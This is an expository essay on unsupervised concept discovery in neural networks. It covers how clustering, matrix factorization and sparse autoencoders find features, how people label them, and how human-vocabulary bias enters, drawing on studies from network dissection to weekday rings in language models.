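# Unsupervised Concept Discovery in Neural Networks and the Labeling of What It Finds

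## Discovering first and naming afterwards

Unsupervised concept discovery is a group of methods for finding what a trained neural network has learned. Researchers record the numbers the network computes as it processes inputs, run an algorithm that searches them for recurring structure, and then try to say what that structure represents. Older methods start with a concept that a person has chosen, such as "striped" or "airplane", and test whether the network represents it. Such a test can only confirm or reject concepts that somebody thought of. Researchers who relied on it alone could easily conclude that networks use the same concepts as people, because they had not looked for any others. One of the main reasons to search first and name afterwards is to avoid human-vocabulary bias, the tendency to find, keep or report only structure for which people already have words.

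### Activations, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called its activation, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron (papers on image networks often write "unit"). Researchers treat an activation of 256 numbers as a vector in a 256-dimensional space and talk about directions in that space. A direction is a fixed set of weights on the neurons, such as a large weight on the third, a small one on the fortieth and a negative one on the ninetieth. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

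Reading a network would be simpler if each neuron stood for one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed with small artificial networks, is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum,

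$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for property $i$ and $f_i$ is the strength of that property in the current input. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Beyond that number some directions must overlap, and anyone who reads off one property also picks up traces of others. The errors stay tolerable as long as few properties are present at once.

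Neurons can also respond to several properties without crowding. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two properties, "blue" and "plural", along perpendicular directions that each lie halfway between the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both properties, even though the directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions rather than by the neurons. Under either explanation, looking at neurons one at a time can mislead, so it makes sense to search for directions or for groups of similar activations.

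Researchers use "feature" both for a thing inside the network and for what that thing represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the first the vehicle and the second the content. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the word to structures that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, but this definition assumes a correspondence that is still in question in unsupervised discovery. In a more neutral usage, a feature is a unit that a discovery method returns (a cluster, a factor or a direction), before anyone has said what it means. The concept is what the feature supposedly stands for, and the label is the word or short description that someone attaches to it. A given feature may not have a concept at all, so this has to be tested. The concept also need not be a human one. Barez and colleagues allow for reusable units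 of information that have no natural description in human terms, and they call the study of such units underexplored.

### Methods that begin with human concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched the neurons of image networks against a fixed stock of labeled things. The stock, a dataset named Broden, merges five earlier collections that mark objects, parts, materials and so on, mostly pixel by pixel, and every class in it corresponds to an English word. A neuron in these networks gives one number for each region of the image, so its activation forms a coarse map. Bau and colleagues set a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations, enlarged the map to the size of the image, and took the area above the threshold as the neuron's own outline $M_k$. They then compared it with the annotated outline $L_c$ of every concept $c$, summing over the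 images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score is 1 when the two outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold. If several concepts pass, the neuron is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

Bau and colleagues also used this score to test whether neurons line up with human concepts better than random directions do. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and rotated the space at random, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because a network that undoes it at the next step gives the same outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network, neurons therefore line up with nameable concepts far more than random directions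 do, which tempers the point about polysemantic neurons. The result also means that the same information can appear to contain many human concepts or few, depending on which directions someone inspects.

Network dissection cannot find any concept outside Broden. A neuron may match an understandable concept and still score badly because the dataset lacks it, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Their check with human raters gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They took neurons for which raters had accepted an earlier, human-written description. In the highest convolutional layer, raters found the Broden label descriptive for 71% of these neurons, against 91% for the human-written one. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Low layers respond mostly to simple colors and textures, and Broden has 584 object classes but only 47 textures and 11 colors, so much of the shortfall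 there is probably due to Broden's vocabulary rather than the network. The comparison also leaves out every neuron whose human-written description the raters rejected, including 39 of the 96 in the lowest layer.

A match can also be doubtful. The algorithm assigned "crosswalk" to one neuron that a person had labeled "horizontal lines", and "chequered" to another that a person had labeled "windows". In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) applies to such cases the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which says that the best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false because the true one may not be in the set. Letting people describe the images freely avoids the limited set, but one image region fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that where a person sees a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

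Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did away with the fixed stock. In their method, TCAV (short for testing with concept activation vectors), the user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. For "striped" these would be pictures of striped things, together with some random pictures; 30 per concept sufficed in one experiment. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept vector $v$. To see whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", one computes for each zebra picture $x$

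$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the network's zebra score $h$ rises as the activation $f(x)$ moves a little way along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had scored high for zebras but failed this test, so they discarded it.

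TCAV can find only concepts the user thinks to ask about, and the user's examples don't fully specify those concepts. When Kim and colleagues used a vector learned from pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because the vector had picked up suits along with whatever else separates pictures of CEOs from random pictures. Räz argues more generally that examples leave a concept's meaning underdetermined because they give only its extension (the things that fall under it), and only part of that.

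Users can at least learn that their list of concepts is too short. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a completeness score, which measures how much of the network's accuracy remains when predictions are based only on how strongly each listed concept is present. The score runs from 0 for random guessing to 1 for matching the full network. In their example, a model reports whether an odd number of coin flips came up heads. The score is 1 if every flip is on the list and drops to 0 if a single flip is missing. A low score doesn't show which concepts are missing, though, and the remedy they describe is for users to label more concepts.

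### The promise of searching without a list

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and two of TCAV's creators objected that methods like TCAV "rely on human bias", since people may fail to choose the right concepts to query. Their method, ACE, cuts the images of a class into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and computes a TCAV score for each group. For basketball images, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball and every other group, though a user testing concepts one by one might never have tried them. The researchers then found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

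Later papers argue more generally for discovering concepts before naming them. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) contrasts tasks in which concepts are inputs ("Does this text mention dogs?") with tasks in which they are outputs, such as finding which concepts predict engagement with news headlines. It recommends sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, for finding previously unknown concepts, including sources of bias in a model and predictors of health outcomes. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly argues that human-defined concepts miss whatever the user does not notice.

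*SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) starts from the observation that a picture contains both things people can name and things nobody has thought of naming, such as the piece of wall between a vent and a door. The method cuts each picture into patches of similar pixels and merges very small or ragged patches into their neighbors. An encoder that other researchers had trained on the ImageNet picture collection, without its labels, turns each patch into an activation, and a clustering algorithm groups the activations. Finally, a network learns to predict every pixel's group from the whole picture, which corrects mistakes such as a bit of wall grouped with patches of sky.

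On COCO-Stuff, a densely annotated collection of photographs, one of SegDiscover's groups contained faces and another contained skiers. The dataset labels both "person". Huang and colleagues conclude that SegDiscover "does not have the bias of the labelers".

The annotators' category did not force the two groups together, and the distinction came out of the activations, so the example is decent evidence that the grouping escaped the annotators' categories. It is no evidence that the description did, because SegDiscover returned two numbered groups of patches, and people named them "faces" and "skiers" after looking at them. Huang and colleagues also describe the contrast as "face vs. body", which is a different proposal, since most bodies are not those of skiers. From a handful of sample patches, we can't tell whether either name is right. The second group might instead collect small upright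 figures, or people against snow.

The evaluation also relied on human labels. To compare SegDiscover with rival methods, Huang and colleagues fixed the number of groups at 27, the number of classes in their version of the dataset, and matched each group to the human label that covered the most pixels in it. Under that rule, both groups of people would presumably count as "person", and the distinction that impressed the researchers would not improve the score.

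### Where people still come in

Discovery in this order takes five steps:

1. Choose a method, for example clustering, which researchers have also applied to the language model BERT, or a sparse autoencoder.
2. Set its size (how many features it may return) and the data it runs on.
3. Name the features.
4. Test whether the names fit.
5. Deal with the unnamed features, those that received no label or only one that failed its test.

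People influence the process through their assumptions about what shape a concept has, their choices about what to keep, and the words they have available for labels.

Every search method relies on assumptions about the shape of concepts. Huang and colleagues assume that a picture divides into connected patches, that patches of the same concept look alike, and that the surrounding scene helps to tell concepts apart. They say nobody could discover concepts without some understanding of the natural world. Yeh and colleagues cite a similar result, that a completely unsupervised procedure cannot produce meaningful hidden variables. Assumptions like Huang's contain no words, but they can still favor things people have words for. For example, the assumption of connected patches suits zebras and street signs much better than a relation between two opposite corners of a picture.

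Selection works differently because the method may well have already found the structure that somebody drops. Ghorbani and colleagues remove segments that fit poorly into their cluster, such as a patch of grass that appears in only one picture of a police van, which they treat as unrelated to the class. This is sensible if the goal is a short explanation that people can follow, but it would also remove a rare pattern that the network does use. Selection also starts before the search, with the choice of data. Huang and colleagues concede that a concept with too few pictures may never form a group.

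Concepts are usually named after they are discovered, and how much harm the names can do depends on whether later steps use them. *ConceptScope* (2025), which applies a sparse autoencoder to images, adds descriptions only for human readers and doesn't use them when it later sorts the concepts, so changing the descriptions would not change the features. *S$^2$COPE* (2026) also needs no human annotation, but the quality of its concepts depends on the vocabulary of a pretrained vision-language model, and the concepts inherit the biases of that model's training data. Even a label that no later step uses affects what readers think the network has learned. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups of segments in one word each. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". On average, 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym, which the researchers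 took as a sign of consistent meaning. The other 44% either saw something else or described the same thing differently.

For some features, no word comes to mind. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that many features of language models do not map cleanly onto human categories, and treats it as an open question whether people could in principle understand the non-human concepts that networks learn. These features are the real test of whether human-vocabulary bias vanishes, shrinks or merely moves to the naming step when the search comes first. If it vanished, a feature without a name would be as likely to reach the final account of the network as a feature with one. If it shrank, the account would at least include things that no prepared list contained, as it did with the basketball jerseys. If it only moved, the search would find unfamiliar structure, but the people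 or language models naming it would discard it or force it under a familiar label.

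## Choosing a discovery method, and what each assumes a concept looks like

A researcher who searches a network without a list of concepts still has to give the algorithm a formula for what counts as a concept, and that formula determines what form the results take. Clustering algorithms return groups of similar activations, matrix factorization returns components that add up to approximate each activation, and sparse autoencoders return directions that are each active on few inputs.

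Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to French and one to legal language. A researcher who doesn't know this records their activations on four texts. An English recipe gives (0,0), an English contract (0,3), a French recipe (4,0) and a French contract (4,3).

### Groups of similar activations

In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses a number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm looks for the division into groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that minimizes

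$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of the activations in group $j$. The algorithm starts from $k$ provisional centers, assigns every activation to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

With two groups, the best division of the four texts is English against French. Every point then lies 1.5 from its group's center, and the squared distances sum to $4 \times 1.5^2 = 9$. Recipes against contracts would put every point 2 from its center, for a sum of 16. Doubling the vertical scale moves the contracts to height 6. The sum for English against French then rises to 36 while the sum for recipes against contracts stays at 16, so the best division switches from language to genre.

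The texts are the same as before, and the network's behavior could be too. In a simple network, doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights the next layer applies to it leaves every answer unchanged. The random rotation of AlexNet showed something similar about directions. A researcher can standardize the data by dividing each neuron's values by their spread, but this assumes that all neurons matter equally. Here, standardizing turns the four points into a square, so the two ways of grouping them tie.

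Hierarchical clustering doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Each activation starts as its own group, the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups, and the researcher later decides where to cut the resulting tree. "Closest" needs a definition once groups have several members. Two common ones are

$$d_{\text{single}}(A,B) = \min_{a \in A,\, b \in B} \lVert a-b \rVert, \qquad d_{\text{complete}}(A,B) = \max_{a \in A,\, b \in B} \lVert a-b \rVert.$$

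At the example's original scale, both definitions first join the two English texts into one group and the two French texts into another, each at distance 3. The last merge happens at distance 4 under single linkage and 5 under complete linkage. The difference is larger for elongated shapes, because single linkage can follow a chain of neighbors whose ends are far apart, while complete linkage keeps groups compact.

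Both k-means and a cut through a tree put each activation in exactly one group. The French contract can go under French, under contracts, or in its own group, but it can't belong to both French and contracts.

### Additive parts and rarely active directions

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows such overlaps. The researcher stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, none of whose entries may be negative, and chooses a number of parts. The algorithm then looks for a matrix of parts $P$ and a matrix of amounts $A$ that solve

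$$\min_{A \ge 0,\; P \ge 0} \lVert X - AP \rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean that the squared errors of all entries are added up. Typical algorithms improve $A$ while holding $P$ fixed, then the reverse. Each activation becomes a sum of parts in various amounts, and since no amount can be negative, one part cannot cancel another.

Two parts, (4,0) and (0,3), are enough to describe the four texts. The French contract consists of one of each, and the English recipe of neither. If the vertical scale doubles, the second part becomes (0,6), but the amount of each part in each text stays the same. NMF therefore finds both properties, whereas k-means could find only one.

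NMF doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose the only activations were (2,1) and (1,2). The parts (1,0) and (0,1) rebuild them exactly, but so do (2,1) and (1,2) themselves, and many pairs in between. NMF also can't run directly on activations that contain negative numbers, which many language model layers produce.

A sparse autoencoder accepts such activations and usually has far more directions than the layer has neurons. In the notation of Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

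$$z = g(W^{\mathsf T} x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d.$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary, and $W$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are further numbers that the SAE learns. In the basic version, $g$ is the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes

$$\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The dictionary directions can have length at most 1, because otherwise training could lower the second term just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

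An SAE with one direction for French and one for legal language reconstructs all four texts exactly, with strengths that add up to $0 + 3 + 4 + 7 = 14$. If the SAE has room for a third direction, it can point that direction straight at the French contract, which lies at distance 5 from the origin. The contract then contributes 5 rather than 7, and the total falls to 12 with no loss of accuracy. The penalty therefore favors a separate feature for "French contract" even though the layer, by construction, represents only French and legal language. Representing a property that is present in half of all texts also incurs a large penalty.

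From the same four points, a researcher may report two languages, two genres, two overlapping properties, or three features, one of which is a combination. Each of these has an English name because the example was built that way, but none of the formulas refers to a name.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Three mathematical results are often cited to argue that no method is free of such preferences, but each rules out something different.

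In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling, which says that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another if all predicates count equally. Each subset of $n$ distinguishable objects defines a predicate, meaning a property that its members have and the others lack, so there are $2^n$ predicates. A predicate that is true of two given objects can include or exclude each of the other $n-2$, so any two objects share exactly $2^{n-2}$ predicates. With four texts, every pair shares 4 of the 16. For example, the French recipe and the French contract share "French", and the English recipe and the French contract share "either both French and legal or neither".

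Any judgment of similarity must therefore give some predicates more weight than others, but the theorem doesn't specify where the weights come from. When similarity is measured by distance between activations, the weights depend partly on the network's training and partly on the researcher's choice of distance formula. They may favor properties that people find natural, but Watanabe's proof gives no reason to expect that.

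Jon Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) concerns methods that take the distances between points and return a division into groups. Kleinberg asked for three properties:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness:** every possible division is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart.

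No method has all three properties. This is easy to see with two points. There is only one distance between them, and rescaling can turn it into any other, so a scale-invariant method must either always join the points or always separate them. Richness requires the method to join them at some distances and separate them at others. For more points, the proof also needs consistency.

Any two of the properties are compatible, and single linkage achieves each pair with a suitable rule for when to stop merging. Stopping at a fixed number of groups, for example, gives up only richness, which is a tolerable loss. The theorem doesn't imply that one grouping is as good as another. It also doesn't explain the switch from language to genre, because scale invariance is about stretching all distances equally, not one axis. But somebody has to choose the stopping rule, and that choice can bring in human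 categories. Huang and colleagues did this openly when they gave SegDiscover as many groups as their dataset had classes.

The third result is about disentanglement, which means recovering the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the color and size of pictured objects. Francesco Locatello and colleagues, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), proved that no method can identify the factors from data alone if it assumes only that they are independent. For any such set of factors, there are infinitely many other sets whose factors each depend on all the original ones but produce data with exactly the same distribution. In the simplest case, two independent, normally distributed factors with equal spread form a round cloud. The cloud looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, so there is no way to tell the original axes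 from the rotated ones.

Further assumptions can break the tie. If most texts have neither property and few have both, the points cluster along two axes, and the rotated axes describe them visibly worse. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make such an argument in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that hidden variables generate the data, that a network trained on classification needs all of them for its task, and that it loses none of them. Its activations are then a linear function of the variables. If the variables are also sparse enough, methods like SAEs can in principle recover them, apart from their order. Klindt and colleagues concede that assuming such a generating process is "somewhat controversial", and an actual SAE may fall short of the ideal method in the proof.

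None of these assumptions involves human language. Klindt and colleagues bring people in only at the last step of their argument, where they propose judging the results by how interpretable they are, since nobody knows the true variables. Their survey includes a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared two factorizations of word data, one sparse and non-negative and the other neither. The two predicted human behavior and brain scans about equally well, but the sparse one scored 92% on a test of interpretability and the other 46%. That difference is a reason to choose the sparse method for its readability, but the other two tests don't indicate that it is also the more accurate description.

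An assumption about the shape of a concept can become a bias toward human words if researchers keep whichever shape gives them the most features they can name, but the assumption alone is not such a bias.

### What each type of SAE can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues worked out what properties a concept must have for different SAEs to capture it. They look at the region of activation space where a feature is active. For the feature to represent one concept, this region must contain that concept's activations and exclude those of other concepts. The function $g$ in the encoder limits the region's possible shapes.

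| SAE type | What $g$ does | Region where a feature is active | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sets negative values to zero | one side of a flat boundary | those a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | sets values below a threshold to zero | one side of a flat boundary | those a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | keeps the $k$ largest values | wedges | those that differ in direction and fill the same number of dimensions |
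| SpaDE | turns distances into strengths that sum to 1 | patches around a learned point | those that lie far enough apart |

SpaDE, their own design, measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned example points, or prototypes, and activates the features whose prototypes are close. The number of active features can vary between inputs. Using distance to prototypes makes this SAE somewhat similar to k-means.

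They first tested the four types on artificial clusters in two dimensions. Some clusters lay among the others, so no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each feature by F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK features had mediocre scores on both kinds of cluster, while SpaDE features scored 1 on both.

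A second set of artificial clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. A single $k$ therefore can't suit both low-dimensional and high-dimensional concepts. The other types of autoencoder adjusted the number of active features to the cluster's dimension, SpaDE most closely.

Similar differences appeared in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for features that matched parts of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU features matched less well than SpaDE's, and the sparsity level at which they matched best was different for each part of speech. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE's features again best matched the ten classes of an image dataset, with perfect scores for a few, such as "French horn" and "gas pump".

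These results are good evidence that SAE types aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that SpaDE is the best choice, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is. Separate round clusters suit a distance-based method like SpaDE, and the tested concepts were all mutually exclusive, whereas a text can be both French and legal. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that the usual plot of reconstruction error against sparsity isn't enough to show which concepts an SAE can extract.

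The abstract of *Projecting Assumptions* mentions "previously hidden concepts", but the paper reports F1 scores only for parts of speech, image classes and clusters the researchers had made. F1 requires a list of correct answers, so it could hardly have been used to score unknown concepts. The experiments show that a badly matched SAE misses concepts people know. It presumably misses unfamiliar ones for the same geometric reasons, but nobody would notice that they were missing.

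### Rings of weekdays and months

All of these SAEs build an activation from single directions, but some properties can't be represented along one direction. On a clock face, horizontal position alone can't distinguish 2 o'clock from 4 o'clock, and vertical position alone can't distinguish 2 o'clock from 10 o'clock. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features of this kind in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

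They needed a way to distinguish a real two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones that happen to sit side by side. Their definition rules out two cases. In one, the coordinates are independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. In the other, the parts never occur together, like breeds of dog. To measure how close a set of points $f$ comes to these cases, they compute

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c} \Pr\left( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]} \right).$$

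$S$ is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations of the axes. $M_\epsilon$ is roughly the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band. A good candidate has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. A ring is a good candidate because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values under every rotation, and no narrow band holds most of the points.

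Engels and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with ten directions scattered them around the circle with no natural choice of position, so naming these features one at a time would mean labeling arbitrary arcs. The researchers therefore clustered the dictionary directions by similarity and examined what each cluster could reconstruct on its own. On artificial data with two circles, this recovered both almost exactly.

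For the language model Mistral 7B, they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbors, dropped the weak links, and treated each group that remained connected as a cluster. Like single linkage, this can put a whole ring of directions in one cluster. Seven directions spaced evenly on a circle have a similarity of 0.62 with their neighbors but −0.90 with the directions nearly opposite, so a method that requires compact clusters would split the ring.

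In GPT-2, a smaller model, the search produced 1,000 clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 by hand and found three striking rings: the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In Mistral they inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters and found the weekdays and months again, with a region for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and one for "winter" between December and January. They had not specified any of these concepts in advance, so the results are a success for searching without a list.

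The rings also affect what the models do. Mistral answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. This shifted the answer almost as much as swapping the entire layer, at least in early layers. The plane from the unsupervised search worked nearly as well as one fitted with knowledge of the days. GPT-2 also has a ring but got only 8 of the 49 right, so a clear shape does not guarantee that a model can use it for the task.

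Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of $S$ and $M_\epsilon$. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These ranks are high, but eight clusters still scored above the weekdays, the best-known example in the field. The researchers write that they don't know why they found so few interpretable rings. There may not be many, the clustering may be too weak, or they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. Someone who had never heard of weekdays could still have noticed seven clumps in a ring, but would have had no reason to pick that cluster out of the top thirty.

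Later work suggests that the clustering is part of the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied curved structures such as temperatures, colors and years in a Llama model. Five types of SAE all spread these over many partly redundant features, each active on a stretch of the curve. These features needn't point in similar directions, so clustering by direction can fail to group them. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features that are active together, or exclude each other, more than their individual frequencies would suggest. For example, a "Monday" feature and a "Thursday" feature belong together partly because they are hardly ever active at once. This approach recovered known structures and found a previously unreported one that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

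The discovery is encouraging, though the search relied partly on human concepts. To choose a measure for grouping features, Bhalla and colleagues compared five on colors, weekdays and temperatures, then based the wider search on the one that did best. A structure that behaves unlike any of those three may be harder to find this way. The new structure they found was also easy to describe in English.

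### How continuous is the ring?

Engels and colleagues noticed that the ring was mostly empty between adjacent days, so they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The first moved the activations slightly toward Sunday and the second slightly toward Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the model represents time continuously.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more strictly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They reproduced the shifts, but these were at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighboring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. The model represents the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time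 by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally strong push along the direction that separates "late" from "early" changed it by one to two hours.

They also steered an early layer around the ring in equal steps and recorded the effect on the rest of the network. Steps near a weekday changed much less than steps between weekdays, as one would expect from seven separate states. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday looked widely scattered. Much of the scatter came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven weekdays together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

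The sensitivity measurements are open to some doubt because low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model uses, and because weekdays are a discrete concept to begin with. The results on the hour are harder to dismiss. If the results hold, seven groups describe the weekdays better than a smooth curve does, and drawing a curve through seven points had made the positions between them look meaningful. K-means on the raw activations would probably not have found those groups either, because the scatter within a day was nearly as large as the gap between neighboring days. To remove this scatter, Gupta and colleagues had to replace each weekday in a text with the other six, which they could do only because they knew the names of the days.

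### The ideal of a theory-free method

The philosopher Mel Andrews would expect human assumptions to keep turning up. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues against the belief that machine learning can extract patterns from data without theory, where "theory" includes any prior conception of the subject. Andrews accepts the moderate doctrine that scientists should confine theory to its proper places so that research doesn't presuppose its own results, but rejects the more extreme ideal that science should minimize theory or eliminate it. Andrews considers that ideal impossible, because every inference from observed cases to new ones needs background assumptions, and harmful, because researchers who believe in it stop looking for the assumptions they have made.

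In support, Andrews cites the no-free-lunch theorems, by which no learning algorithm does better than another on average if all possible learning problems are equally likely. These theorems are about learning from labeled examples, and Andrews admits to reading them with "some artistic license". The results of Watanabe, Kleinberg and Locatello are more relevant to concept discovery.

The practical warning comes from biology, where researchers often compress measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in single cells into a flat picture, then use it to identify groups of cells. Chari and Pachter, whose critique Andrews relies on, tested this procedure on a shape they already knew. The picture hid the shape and showed groups that weren't there, although supporters have praised the procedure as free of human bias.

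Researchers can make similar mistakes in concept discovery. Someone who ran k-means on the four texts and concluded that the network divides them by language would be mistaking a choice of scale for a finding. A ReLU autoencoder can miss a concept because a flat boundary can't isolate it, so missing it doesn't show that the concept is absent. Engels and colleagues took more care, defining what they meant by a two-dimensional feature and testing their search on synthetic circles, a check that Chari and Pachter found lacking in biology. Their suggestion that the ring is continuous had no such check until Gupta and colleagues supplied one with the "dusty Monday" examples.

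Andrews's remedy is harder to apply to concept discovery. Andrews endorses Chari and Pachter's recommendation of targeted analyses, which specify in advance which features of the data are under investigation. Specifying the concepts in advance would bring back the prepared list and the bias that the search was meant to avoid. But the argument is only that a search needs some theory, and a theory about shape is enough to begin one. Engels and colleagues' definition contains nothing about calendars, yet a ranking based on it placed the weekdays ninth among 1,000 clusters. The ranking didn't show what the eight clusters above them represent.

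## Setting the size, data and random seed, and checking what stays the same

Two researchers can train the same type of SAE on the same layer of the same network and get different features. Each chooses which inputs to run through the network, how many features the dictionary can hold and how many can be active at once. Training also starts from random numbers set by the random seed, and a researcher who trains several SAEs has to pick one to study before labeling its features.

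The choice of inputs matters because most of an SAE's features represent whatever is common in them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a very small language model as it processed the Pile, a large text collection. One feature responds to "pone", the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The Pile contains so many scientific papers that this feature is active on 0.02% of tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. An SAE trained on novels would presumably have no such feature.

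Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured the effect on artificial data, where they knew the true features and their frequencies. The number of dictionary features an SAE learned for a group of true features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. Text collections reflect what people choose to write about, so this probably favors familiar subjects before anyone starts naming features.

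### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues also varied the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 features, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, which the researchers worked out only after noticing its strong response to a token that encodes six spaces. With 16,384 features there were many more base64 features, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

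The decoded-text feature shows the value of searching without a predefined list of concepts, since hardly anyone would have thought to include it. A less patient reader would have recorded it as unnamed. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an idealized set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, a dictionary's size would affect only how much detail it gives about those features.

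Feature absorption doesn't fit this picture so well. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for the various spellings of "short" was active instead. Removing this second feature made the model much worse at identifying the first letter of "short". When the researchers took out only the part of it that pointed along the "starts with S" direction, the rest no longer had much effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

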